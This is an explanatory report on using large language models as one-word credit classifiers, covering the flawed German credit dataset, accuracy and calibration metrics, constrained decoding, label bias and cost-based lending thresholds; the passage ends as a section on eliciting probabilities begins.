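# Large language models as credit classifiers: how reliable one-word answers are and what automated lending decisions risk

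## How a loan application becomes a one-word answer

Credit scoring estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, based on what the lender knows about them. Lenders use the estimate to decide whom to lend to, at what interest rate and on what terms. In recent years researchers have tried getting this estimate from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They write out the applicant's details as text, give the text to the model and tell it to reply with one word, "good" or "bad". How far a lender could rely on that word depends on how the model produces it and how often it correctly predicts whether borrowers repay.

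Statistical scoring is much older than language models. *Mathematisch-Statistische Verfahren zur Formalisierung des Kreditentscheidungsprozesses* (Müller-Schwerin and Strack, 1977) explains that lenders adopted it to avoid the weaknesses of subjective appraisals and to make sound decisions quickly. The method needs records of past loans with known outcomes. Those outcomes are labelled "good" or "bad", but the definitions vary between datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the data behind fairness research, reports that in the German data used in many experiments, a loan is good if the borrower paid every instalment on time and bad for anything from a late payment to default. *Empowering Many, Biasing a Few* (Feng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) also uses records from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender, which separate fully repaid loans from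 those that ended in default. A loan repaid late but in full would therefore be bad in the German data and good in the Lending Club data.

A fitted classifier is a statistical model whose parameters an analyst estimates from such past loans. The traditional choice in credit scoring is logistic regression, which gives each feature of an application a weight and adds the results up:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

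Here p is the probability that the loan goes bad, the x's are the features (such as the length of the loan or the applicant's savings), and the b's are the weights. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

The German credit dataset, for example, covers 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. The percentages in Universität Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, a German-language code table for the data, imply that 135 of the 274 borrowers with no current account at the bank turned out bad. Of the 394 who had at least 200 marks in their account, or had held a salary account for at least a year, 46 turned out bad. A logistic regression using only this feature would put the first group's risk at 49% and the second's at 12%. The weight separating them would be about 2.0, the difference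 between their log odds. A full model does the same with all its features at once. The lender then picks a cut-off and refuses applicants whose risk is above it.

A language model is used without this fitting. Its developers train it on a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes by producing one token at a time. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on requests and suitable replies, so it tends to follow the instructions in its prompt (the text a user gives it). It may never have seen a table of loans. If the prompt contains no past cases, the model has to rely on the connections it learned in training between phrases such as "unemployed" or "owns a property" and money trouble.

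### From table row to prompt

Banks keep their records in tables, but language models read text. Converting tables into text is called serialization. Feng and colleagues used two methods of serialization for a benchmark of nine financial datasets. Where column names had been removed for confidentiality, as in a set of Australian credit applications, they listed symbols ("A1", "A2" and so on) with their values. They wrote a sentence for each column when the columns' meanings were known, as in the German data.

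One German applicant looks like this in the table:

`A11 48 A34 A41 6143 A61 A75 4 A92 A101 4 A124 58 A142 A153 2 A172 1 A191 A201`

The application has 20 features. Some are numbers, including the length of the loan (48 months), the amount (6,143 marks) and the applicant's age (58). The codes beginning with "A" stand for categories, which are defined in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), the version of the data that most researchers have used.

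The benchmark's prompts are public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The prompt for the row above begins with an instruction to evaluate the customer's creditworthiness and "Respond with only either 'good' or 'bad'." (The benchmark's Australian prompt makes the same request without "only".) The instruction is followed by one worked example, a client with a stable income, no previous debts and a property, whom the model should classify as good. There is no example of a bad client. The prompt presents the row as 20 short sentences with the same pattern, such as "The state of Credit amount is 6143" and "The state of Housing is for free". It ends with "Answer:", and the model supplies the next word. The recorded label for this applicant, which the model does not see, is "bad".

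Other researchers have converted the same data to text differently. In *Comparing credit risk estimates in the GEN-AI era*, a study from the credit-information company CRIF, Lavecchia, Fadanelli and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for "low" or "high" risk and included 50 or 250 past cases in the prompt. They presented each applicant both as a list of field names with values and as a paragraph of prose. In the published examples, the facts differ between the two versions. An applicant whose list has "Foreign Worker" set to true appears in the prose as "a domestic worker", a phrase that could also mean a household servant. Whoever writes the template decides how applicants are described, and a mistake in it affects every application that uses it.

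### The errors in the German data

The worst errors in the German data were made long before anyone used it in prompts. Fabris and colleagues trace the records to a bank, most likely Hypo Bank, where Walter Häußler used them for a doctoral thesis in the late 1970s. Hans Hofmann of the University of Hamburg later passed them on, and they reached the UCI repository in 1994 with errors in the key that explains their codes. The statistician Ulrike Grömping documented these errors in 2019. The repository now offers a corrected version, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), and attributes "severe errors in the coding information" to the old one.

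The Universität Hamburg table shows how these errors affect the description of the applicant above. For most of the faulty fields, the last digit of the 1994 code matches the bank's code, but the bank's code has a different meaning. In the foreign-worker field, the meanings are reversed.

| Field | Code | Wording in the prompt | Meaning in the bank's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current account | A11 | smaller than 0 DM | no current account at the bank |
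| Credit history | A34 | critical account, or credits elsewhere | earlier loans at the bank duly repaid |
| Purpose | A41 | car (used) | new car |
| Savings | A61 | smaller than 100 DM | unknown, or no savings account |
| Instalment rate | 4 | 4, as a percentage of income | under 20% of disposable income |
| Status and sex | A92 | female: divorced, separated or married | the same, or a single man |
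| Property | A124 | unknown or no property | house or land |
| Housing | A153 | for free | owner-occupied |
| Foreign worker | A201 | yes | no |

So the prompt describes a foreign woman with an overdrawn account, a critical credit history, free lodging and no known property. The actual borrower was a homeowner who was not a foreign worker, may have been a man, and had repaid earlier loans at the bank without trouble. The loan still went bad, so a model that answers "bad" is marked correct even though it based its answer on a mostly false description.

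Fabris and colleagues note that the errors don't affect the numerical results of ordinary methods, because swapping the names of two categories leaves the numbers given to a fitted classifier unchanged. The errors can affect a language model, which reads the names. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy et al., 2021) reports that 88.3% of the applicants with "no checking account" were good credit risks. These are actually the 394 customers with healthy balances or salary accounts, of whom 348 repaid as agreed. A fitted classifier learns from past loans that the category is safe, whatever its name. A language model given no past cases would have to guess this even though the name suggests otherwise. Some of the gap between language models and fitted classifiers on this dataset may therefore come from errors in the key, and running the same prompts with the corrected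 wording would show how much.

Because of these errors, the data can also show little about discrimination. Of the three sensitive fields, sex, age and foreign-worker status, only age is labelled correctly. Sex shares a field with marital status, and nobody can recover it because single men and non-single women have the same code. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* nevertheless counts 310 women and 690 men in its 2022 analysis. The Hamburg table gives separate percentages for the two groups behind the shared code, and they imply that about 204 of the 310 people counted as women were single men, while 92 single women were counted as men. Feng and colleagues looked for bias in this dataset by sex and foreign-worker status, the two mislabelled fields.

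Even with a perfect key, the sample would be odd. It contains only people whom a bank clerk had already judged creditworthy, so it cannot show how a model would treat the full range of applicants. The compilers also included far more bad loans than the bank had, to bring the two groups closer in size, so 30% is not a real default rate. The loans are also half a century old. Despite these flaws, *Representation Fidelity* (2026) used the dataset as the basis for a new collection of loan applicants' self-descriptions, on the view that the flaws matter less for that purpose than for credit scoring.

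### Counting right and wrong answers

Once a model has answered for every applicant, researchers compare its answers with the recorded labels. Suppose two models classify all 1,000 German applicants. One always answers "good", and the other gives mixed answers. The second model's counts are invented for illustration.

| Recorded outcome | Always "good": answers "good" | Always "good": answers "bad" | Mixed: answers "good" | Mixed: answers "bad" |
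|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 good | 700 | 0 | 550 | 150 |
| 300 bad | 300 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

Accuracy is the share of labels that are right, and both models score 70%. The first has learned nothing and does not need to read the applications. Its score is the majority baseline, the accuracy from giving every applicant the more common label. On this dataset, accuracy is therefore evidence of skill only above 70%. Lavecchia and colleagues mistakenly attribute the figure of 0.7 to a "perfectly random evaluator". A coin toss would be right half the time, and a model that answered "bad" at random for 30% of applicants would be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that picks up something about risk can thus still score below 70% if it labels too many applicants "bad".

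Small test sets make the comparison even less certain. CRIF's study and the benchmark by Feng and colleagues each set aside 300 German applicants for testing. With a sample that small, the 95% interval around an accuracy of about 70% is roughly 5 points in either direction, so 73% on one such test is weak evidence that a model beats the baseline.

Recall is the share of a group that the model finds. Recall for bad loans is zero for the constant model and 50% for the mixed one, which finds 150 of 300. Precision is the share of a model's "bad" answers that are right, which is also 150 of 300 for the mixed model. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 0.50 for the mixed model. But F1 depends on which group the researcher treats as the target. With good loans as the target, the constant model scores 0.82 and the mixed model 0.79, even though the constant model ignores the applications.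 Feng and colleagues used the more common label as the target.

The Matthews correlation does not have this weakness, because it uses all four counts and comes out the same whichever group is the target. Write a for bad loans that the model calls bad, d for good loans that it calls good, b for good loans that it calls bad and c for bad loans that it calls good. Then

Matthews correlation = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

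A perfect model scores 1, and a model whose labels have no relation to the outcomes scores about 0. The mixed model scores 0.29. For the constant model, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which researchers by convention report as 0. Feng and colleagues used this measure for their more lopsided datasets. They left it out for the German one, which they considered fairly balanced, although several of the models they tested tended to give everyone the same label. They also recorded a "Miss" rate, the share of cases that a model failed to answer, for example by refusing or writing something irrelevant.

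All of these measures treat a label only as right or wrong, although the 1994 documentation sets the cost of accepting a bad borrower at five times that of refusing a good one. They also ignore the model's confidence. AUC, which Kraus's Munich thesis on credit scoring lists among the field's most common measures, is based on rankings instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad borrower ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lenders often rescale it as the Gini coefficient, 2 × AUC − 1. Lavecchia and colleagues put the usual minimum for a credit model at a Gini of 40% (AUC 0.70) and say that strong models exceed 60% (AUC 0.80).

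One-word answers almost inevitably have a low AUC, because they sort a thousand people into two groups and leave everyone within a group tied. The mixed model's AUC is 0.64 and the constant model's is 0.5. To rank people more finely, Lavecchia and colleagues used the probability that GPT-4o had assigned to "low" before it answered, instead of the word itself.

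## How the model picks the word

A language model such as GPT-4o gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, the full list of tokens it can produce, and a simple rule then uses the scores to choose one. GPT-4o therefore has a probability for "low" before it answers. The same scores can lead to "good", "bad" or a refusal to answer, depending on which tokens the software accepts.

### From scores to one token

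*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes the process for policymakers. The model splits the prompt into tokens, converts them into lists of numbers and processes them all together. It then outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete.

The probabilities come from the scores through a formula known as softmax. If token i has the score zᵢ, which can be any number, then

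p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the model departs from its most probable next token. A low temperature widens the differences between scores, and a high one narrows them. By convention, a temperature of 0 means the software always takes the top token.

Suppose a credit prompt ends with "Answer:" and only four tokens score high enough to matter. The table uses invented scores and a temperature of 1.

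| Next token | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Only "good" and "bad" allowed | "Good" counted as "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 3.0 | 20.09 | 49% | – | – |
| "bad" | 2.2 | 9.03 | 22% | 55% | 43% |
| "good" | 2.0 | 7.39 | 18% | 45% | 57% |
| "Good" | 1.5 | 4.48 | 11% | – | (included above) |

If the software takes the top token, the reply begins with "I" and might read "I cannot assess this applicant without knowing their income". If the software samples, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about half of the replies to this prompt would begin with "I". At a temperature of 0.5 the share rises to 72%, and at 2 it falls to 36%.

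### What happens when only two labels are allowed

A lender's software can't do much with a sentence that begins with "I". The prompt can ask for one word, but an instruction does not stop the model from writing something else, which is why Feng and colleagues had to record a "Miss" rate. Constrained decoding does stop it. At each step the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest until they add up to 1. In the example:

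p("bad", given that only the two labels are allowed) = 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.18) = 0.55

The software now returns "bad". Nothing in its output shows that the model had given 49% to a reply that was probably a hedge or a refusal. Even a near-certain refusal would leave no trace. If the score of "I" were 7 instead of 3, its probability would be 98%, and the forced choice would still be 55% to 45%, because that choice depends only on the gap between the two labels' scores:

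log(p / (1 − p)) = z("bad") − z("good")

Here p is the forced probability of "bad". The left side is the same as in logistic regression, but the two scores on the right come from the model's general training on text rather than from past loans.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proved in *Constrained Decoding* that constrained decoding cannot lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt, the expected format and any written reasoning stay the same and the correct answer is among those allowed. The proof holds because scaling divides the correct answer's probability by a number no greater than 1. If the applicant in the example did default, scaling raises the chance of the correct label from 22% to 55%, but it also raises the chance of the wrong label from 18% to 45%. On a benchmark, every applicant has a recorded label, so the correct answer is always allowed. For a lender, the correct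 response may be something else, such as asking for a missing payslip, which a list of two labels excludes.

"Good" with a capital letter is a separate token from "good". If the software adds their probabilities together, the answer changes from "bad" to "good", as the last column of the table shows, although the model's scores stay the same. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) combined variants in this way for yes-or-no answers, adding the probability of "Yes" with a space before it to that of "Yes" without one.

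Labels that take up several tokens cause further problems. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Llama models, which split "SUPPORTS" into "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and "REFUTES" into "REF" and "UTES". The probability of a whole label is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. In rare cases, the most probable first token belonged to one label while the other label was more probable as a whole. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that longer labels also tend to get lower probabilities, whether or not they fit the case, because every factor in the product is at most 1. Averaging over the number of tokens does not solve this, because it favours labels whose later tokens are easy to predict from the first. The wording of the labels would therefore bias a choice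 between "creditworthy" and "not creditworthy".

Outsiders cannot always check this. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), users could see the probabilities of only the few most probable tokens in ChatGPT, and none in Gemini.

### Label bias

Label bias, or response bias, is a model's tendency to favour a label for reasons unrelated to the applicant. In its simplest form it adds a constant to the gap between the two scores for every applicant, so it mostly changes the answers for borderline applicants. The gap in the example is 0.2 in favour of "bad", so a bias of 0.3 towards "good" would reverse the answer. An applicant with a gap of 2, for whom the forced probability of "bad" is 88%, would still get "bad".

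Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, ran the original experiments on GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-3, before instruction tuning became standard. In one test they asked GPT-3 whether film reviews were positive or negative and put four labelled reviews in the prompt. With one set of four, merely changing their order moved accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. They traced this instability to three biases:

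- GPT-3 favoured the label that was most frequent among the examples.
- It favoured labels near the end of the prompt. When three positive reviews came before a negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
- It favoured words that are common in ordinary text. When it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

"Calibrate Before Use" measured the combined effect of GPT-3's label biases by replacing the review with "N/A". A model without label bias would give each label 50%, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The paper used this result to correct the model's other answers. In another case, GPT-3 gave "Positive" such high probabilities that the usual 50% cut-off produced many false positives. With a 68% cut-off, its accuracy was 94%. So the probabilities separated the reviews well, and most of the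 errors came from the choice of cut-off.

The German credit prompt names "good" before "bad", and its only worked example is a good client. Both features mattered in these experiments. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy often fell when they went from no examples to one, because GPT-3 kept repeating the example's label. On the encyclopedia task, it fell from 36.0% to 25.9%. Several of the models that Feng and colleagues tested gave nearly every applicant the same label. Label bias could explain this, but so could an inability to tell the applicants apart.

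Newer models still have label bias, but its size and direction vary widely. Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama3.1 families on question sets in which "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. All 12 leaned moderately towards "no". Larger and instruction-tuned versions usually leaned less. On a set of reading questions, the base version of Llama3.1-8B had a bias score equivalent to giving one of the two answers 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the instruction-tuned version.

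Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models with questions such as whether someone who will "probably" attend a party "might" attend it. They turned off written reasoning wherever they could and scored each model by its accuracy on questions whose answer was "yes" or on those whose answer was "no", whichever was lower. Tossing a coin would score 0.5, and always giving the same answer would score 0. Only nine models scored above 0.5, including Claude Opus 4.7 (0.57) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.64). GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.46.

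These scores understate how well the strongest models would do on a plainly worded credit question. Half of the questions contained a negation, such as "Is it false that...?", and Opus 4.7 lost most of its marks on those. On the questions without one, it was right 89% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 87% when it was "no", so it barely favoured either answer. For GPT-5.4-mini the figures were 67% and 89%, so it clearly favoured "no" even when the wording was simple.

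A model's lean towards "no" could come from the word itself, its place in the list of options or a tendency to reject things. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these possibilities with 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Huang asked about the same moral dilemmas with "approve" and with "oppose", printed "yes" first or last, and in other trials replaced the two words with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no pull towards either word, but it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever word or letter stood for it. Swapping only the order and the wording of the options would not have revealed this.

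The evidence is mixed on whether models favour an option because of its position. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a small model, Phi-3-mini, that answered "A" to a question about radiators in all four orders of the options. When the correct option, "heat", was not at A, it received 32% to 44% of the probability, and the option at A received the rest. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found no position bias in any of eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Shuffling the options changed the result on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for the leading models and on 25% to 30% for small ones, but the changes helped the small models about as often as they hurt them. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, choosing among answers to questions about videos, no longer favoured the first option but still chose the last one too rarely.

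Part of the disagreement probably comes from how hard the questions were for each model. Huang found that the pulls vanished on dilemmas where a model clearly favored one answer and were largest where it was nearly evenly split. The leading models answer almost all law school questions correctly, so a small pull has little chance to change their answers. Repayment is much harder to predict from an application form. If many applicants are close calls for the model, a pull with no visible effect on an exam could decide many of their labels.

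### When the first token and the written reply disagree

Many tests take the model's answer from its scores rather than from text it writes. The software compares the scores of the allowed labels at the first position of the response and records the highest-scoring label. This made sense for older models that only continued a text, but an instruction-tuned model may begin with "Sure" or refuse, in which case its actual answer comes later or not at all.

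Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two methods disagree. They gave six Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral chat models 414 survey questions on public issues, each with its options in ten orders. They compared the option letter that had the highest first-token probability with the choice in the written reply, which a separately trained model extracted with 99% accuracy. The two differed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model, and the rate fell to 13.3% for the largest.

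Refusals caused a large part of the mismatch. The smallest Llama 2 model refused to answer about half of the survey questions, but the first-token method still recorded an opinion for each one. A considerable share of the mismatch remained after accounting for refusals. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six. Showing them a sample reply, "Answer: C", often made it worse. For the largest Llama 2 model, the first-token method then picked C about 85% of the time, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

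A second study, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), gave four models exam questions and told them to reply with only a single letter. The mismatch ranged from 10.2% for Mistral-7b to 56.8% for Gemma-7b. Gemma usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so its first token was not a choice. Its accuracy was 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written reply. Reading Gemma's third token and Llama's second instead helped only slightly. Written replies were less affected by typing errors and reordered options, except for Mistral, where the two methods did about equally well.

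How far these findings apply to a credit system depends on how the system uses the reply. They apply directly if the software compares the first-token scores of "good" and "bad" when the model would otherwise have started with something else, but not if it searches the whole reply for a label. If the software allows only those two tokens and stops after one, there is no written reply to check the label against. The same problem may still exist, because without these limits the model might have refused, explained that the case was unclear, or given one label and then retracted it.

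A lender can check for this by running the same prompts without the restriction and adding up the probabilities of the two labels and their variants. If the total is close to 100%, forcing the choice discards almost none of the probability. In the invented example, the total is 51%.

The models in both 2024 studies are old. Newer ones follow format instructions better, but they can also begin their answers in very uniform ways. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B put nearly all of its probability on one first token when it solved school mathematics problems. When the researchers made it start with other tokens, its solutions were correct almost as often. Its near-certainty about the first token therefore reflected a habit of phrasing and was little guide to whether the answer would be right. This finding applies to the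 opening of a worked solution, and not to cases where the first token is the label itself, because changing the label changes the answer.

### Answering before or after the working

A language model generates each token from the text before it. If it gives the label first, it picks the label from p(label | prompt), but if it writes out its reasoning first, it picks from p(label | prompt, reasoning). An explanation that follows the label can't affect which label the model picks.

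The German applicant asked for 6,143 marks over 48 months. A model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict can calculate that this is about 128 marks a month before interest and use that figure. If it must begin with "good" or "bad", it can rely only on the internal computation that turns the prompt into scores, which has a fixed number of steps however complicated the case is.

Answering without written reasoning limits the problems a language model can solve, but this may not matter much for credit. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model confined to a finite set of outputs, with no written reasoning, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. A logistic credit model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off, and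 this calculation falls within that class. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that a language model could score loans well in one word.

Experiments on format limits started a dispute. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free replies with replies in rigid formats such as JSON, which puts each piece of information in a named field, across five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. Stricter formats generally lowered accuracy on mathematics and word puzzles. In a puzzle that required joining the last letters of several names, every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model gave its answer before any reasoning. On classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases or sorting financial texts into five categories, the rigid format often did as well as free text or better, perhaps because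 it ruled out invalid answers.

Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objected that the comparison was unfair because some of the prompts for the JSON tests did not mention JSON or the fields to fill in. Kurt works for .txt, which makes software for constraining replies, and so has a stake in the question. With matching prompts, Llama-3-8B did slightly better with constraints on all three reasoning tasks, for example 77% against 73% on the last-letter puzzle. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reproduced this result and then tested GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy differed little on two tasks. On the third, tracking objects as people swapped them, accuracy without examples was 95% in free text and 90% in constrained JSON. With three examples in the prompt, the figures were 93% and 66%.

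Neither reply retested classification, because the original study had found that formats helped there. A credit label is a classification in form, but these experiments don't show whether it also benefits from step-by-step reasoning, since none of them included loans.

Lee and colleagues (2026) explain much of the disagreement by separating the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Across six models with downloadable weights, 39 of 72 comparisons showed a significant loss of accuracy or other change, and in 36 of those the change was already present when the prompt only asked for the format. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format. Enforcement could still cause large losses for particular combinations of model, task and format. GPT-5.4-nano, for example, lost 59 points on mathematics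 when the software forced it to write in XML, another structured format.

Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that constraints matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. In one of their tests, models reasoned freely about last-letter puzzles and the software then constrained only the final answer. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 86.8% to 89.9%. This result does not support using a bare one-word answer, because both versions drew on the same written reasoning. The proof has the same condition, so its guarantee does not cover a one-word limit, which removes the reasoning.

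Letting a model reason before it gives a short answer recovers most of the lost accuracy. Lee and colleagues tried two ways to do this with the six downloadable models. In the first, the model answered freely and a second request put the answer into the required format. Accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in 2. In the second, the model wrote hidden reasoning before its formatted answer, and accuracy rose in 43 comparisons and fell in 11. These gains came on science questions, mathematics and logic puzzles, where enough careful work leads to the right answer. Reasoning cannot recover much of what decides whether a borrower repays, such as a future illness or job loss, because that information is not in the application.

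Many current models can reason in this way before a one-word answer, but a lender should check that they do. In Huang's trials, Claude Sonnet 5 at its low reasoning setting wrote no reasoning in 99.1% of calls, and Sonnet 4.6 wrote none in 96.5%. Where models did reason at length, the largest pulls towards a word or position shrank. Claude Sonnet 4.5's combined pull of 0.91, for example, fell by 0.70. Other pulls remained. At its highest tested setting, GPT-5.6-Luna still had a pull of 0.22 towards the affirmative verdict, about half its pull without reasoning.

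Huang also tested the models without giving them labels to choose from. The models gave their decisions in their own words, and a second model converted each reply into a label or recorded that it contained no clear decision. Two different converting models gave the same result for 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. Between 1% and 2% of the replies contained no clear decision. A lender using this method could send those cases to a person, whereas a forced choice would have labeled each one "good" or "bad".

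## What one word leaves out: probability, threshold and cost

A lender usually loses far more on a borrower who defaults than it earns from one who repays. It should therefore refuse some applicants who will probably repay, and to decide which ones, it needs each applicant's probability of default. A model that outputs "good" whenever "good" is the more likely label does not provide that probability.

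### The cost rule and the threshold

The cost table that the UCI Machine Learning Repository publishes with the German data charges 5 for labelling a bad customer "good", 1 for labelling a good customer "bad" and nothing for a correct label. If p is the probability that a loan goes bad, then

expected cost of approving = 5p

expected cost of refusing = 1 − p

Approving is cheaper when 5p < 1 − p, which means p < 1/6, or about 16.7%.

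| Risk of a bad loan | Likelier label | Expected cost of approving | Expected cost of refusing | Cheaper decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | good | 0.25 | 0.95 | approve |
| 30% | good | 1.50 | 0.70 | refuse |
| 45% | good | 2.25 | 0.55 | refuse |
| 60% | bad | 3.00 | 0.40 | refuse |

The first three applicants would all be labelled "good", although approving the third costs nine times as much on average as approving the first. When the risk is between 1/6 and 1/2, following the more likely label leads to the more expensive decision.

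The same thing happens across the whole dataset. Answering "good" for all 1,000 applicants costs 1,500, because 300 bad loans cost 5 each. Answering "bad" for everyone costs 700, although it is right only 30% of the time. The mixed model in the earlier invented example was right 70% of the time but costs 900: 750 for the 150 bad loans it approved and 150 for the good customers it refused. Of the 700 people it calls good, 21% turn out bad, which is above 1/6, so under this rule the lender would do better to refuse them too.

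Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, objects that this cost table is inconsistent. Refusing an applicant affects the bank's money the same way whether or not that person would have repaid, but the table charges 1 if they would have and 0 if they wouldn't. In a consistent version, a repaid loan earns 1, a default loses 5 and a refusal changes nothing. Approving then gains (1 − p) − 5p on average, which is positive when p < 1/6, so the threshold stays the same. Refusing everyone now yields 0 and approving everyone loses 800, the same gap as before. The objection doesn't affect the decision about any one applicant, but it matters when comparing the bank's results across different groups of applicants.

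The five-to-one ratio is a round figure for one dataset. If a repaid loan earns g and a default loses l, the lender should approve when the probability of default, p, is less than g / (g + l). With a profit of 100 and a loss of 1,900, the threshold is 5%. Elkan notes that these amounts can vary from case to case, so the threshold can vary too. A prompt could state the costs and ask for a decision, but the lender could not tell from a one-word answer whether the model had estimated the risk well or applied the rule correctly.

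A worked example from the Python library scikit-learn, *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, shows how much the cut-off matters for a fitted classifier. It uses a model built from decision trees and holds out 250 German applicants for testing, 75 of them bad credit risks. With a cut-off of 50%, the model's errors had a total cost of 232, whereas refusing all 250 applicants would have cost 175. Tuning the cut-off to minimize cost on the training data reduced the cost on the test applicants to 134.

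The chosen cut-off was 2%, far below the 1/6 that would apply if the model's probabilities were right. Chance may explain part of the difference, since the training data has only 750 loans. But a cut-off this low also suggests that the model estimated very low risks for many people who went on to default.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens: among all applicants to whom it gives a risk of r, a share r turns out bad. No single loan can confirm or refute this, because a borrower with a true risk of 10% will still default one time in ten. Researchers therefore sort applicants into bins by predicted risk, usually ten, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share who defaulted. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of people in each bin:

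ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |share bad in bin m − average predicted risk in bin m|

If a model gives 100 people a risk of about 10% and 25 of them default, that bin is off by 15 points.

Good calibration does not make a model useful. A model that gives every German applicant a risk of 30% is perfectly calibrated on that dataset, but it can't tell one applicant from another. The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with 1 for a bad loan and 0 for a good one, so lower is better:

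Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives the classical way to split this score:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Here the calibration error is the average squared gap between predicted and observed rates. Resolution measures how widely the observed rates differ between people with different predictions. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of bad loans, and in the German data it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The constant 30% forecast has no calibration error and no resolution, so it scores 0.21. Any model that scores above 0.21 on this data gives worse probabilities than this constant forecast, which uses no information from the applications.

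One-word answers score badly on this measure. If a lender reads "good" as 0% risk and "bad" as 100%, every mistake adds a full point, so the mixed model scores 0.30. If the lender instead used how often each word was wrong in the past, 21% for "good" and 50% for "bad", the score would be 0.19. That is only slightly better than the constant forecast, because everyone with the same word gets the same risk.

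*CredWise* (2026) shows why a Brier score needs such a comparison. It tested XGBoost, a common fitted classifier, on loans from 2018 and then corrected its probabilities without changing the order of applicants. The correction improved the Brier score from 0.216 to 0.127. Only 15.75% of the loans were bad, so giving every loan that probability would have scored 0.133. The corrected probabilities were therefore only slightly better than this simple forecast, and the original ones were much worse.

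Calibration also depends on the population. Because bad loans are over-represented in the German dataset, a model calibrated on it would overstate the risk of the bank's ordinary applicants. Elkan proved a formula for correcting this, on the assumption that the good borrowers and the bad borrowers each look the same in both populations. In terms of odds, it is

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

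where b is the share of bad loans in the data, b′ is the share among the lender's real applicants, and p and p′ are one applicant's risk before and after the correction. Suppose that 5% of real loans go bad. An applicant with a risk of 30% in the dataset then has a real risk of 5%, and the lender should approve. Under the 5-to-1 rule, it should approve anyone whose risk in the dataset is below 62%. A language model that is given neither past cases nor the default rate has to guess b′.

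### Reading a probability from the scores or asking for one

There are two ways to get a probability from a language model: read it from the scores the model gives to the two labels, or prompt the model to write a number. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) compared these methods on 17 models.

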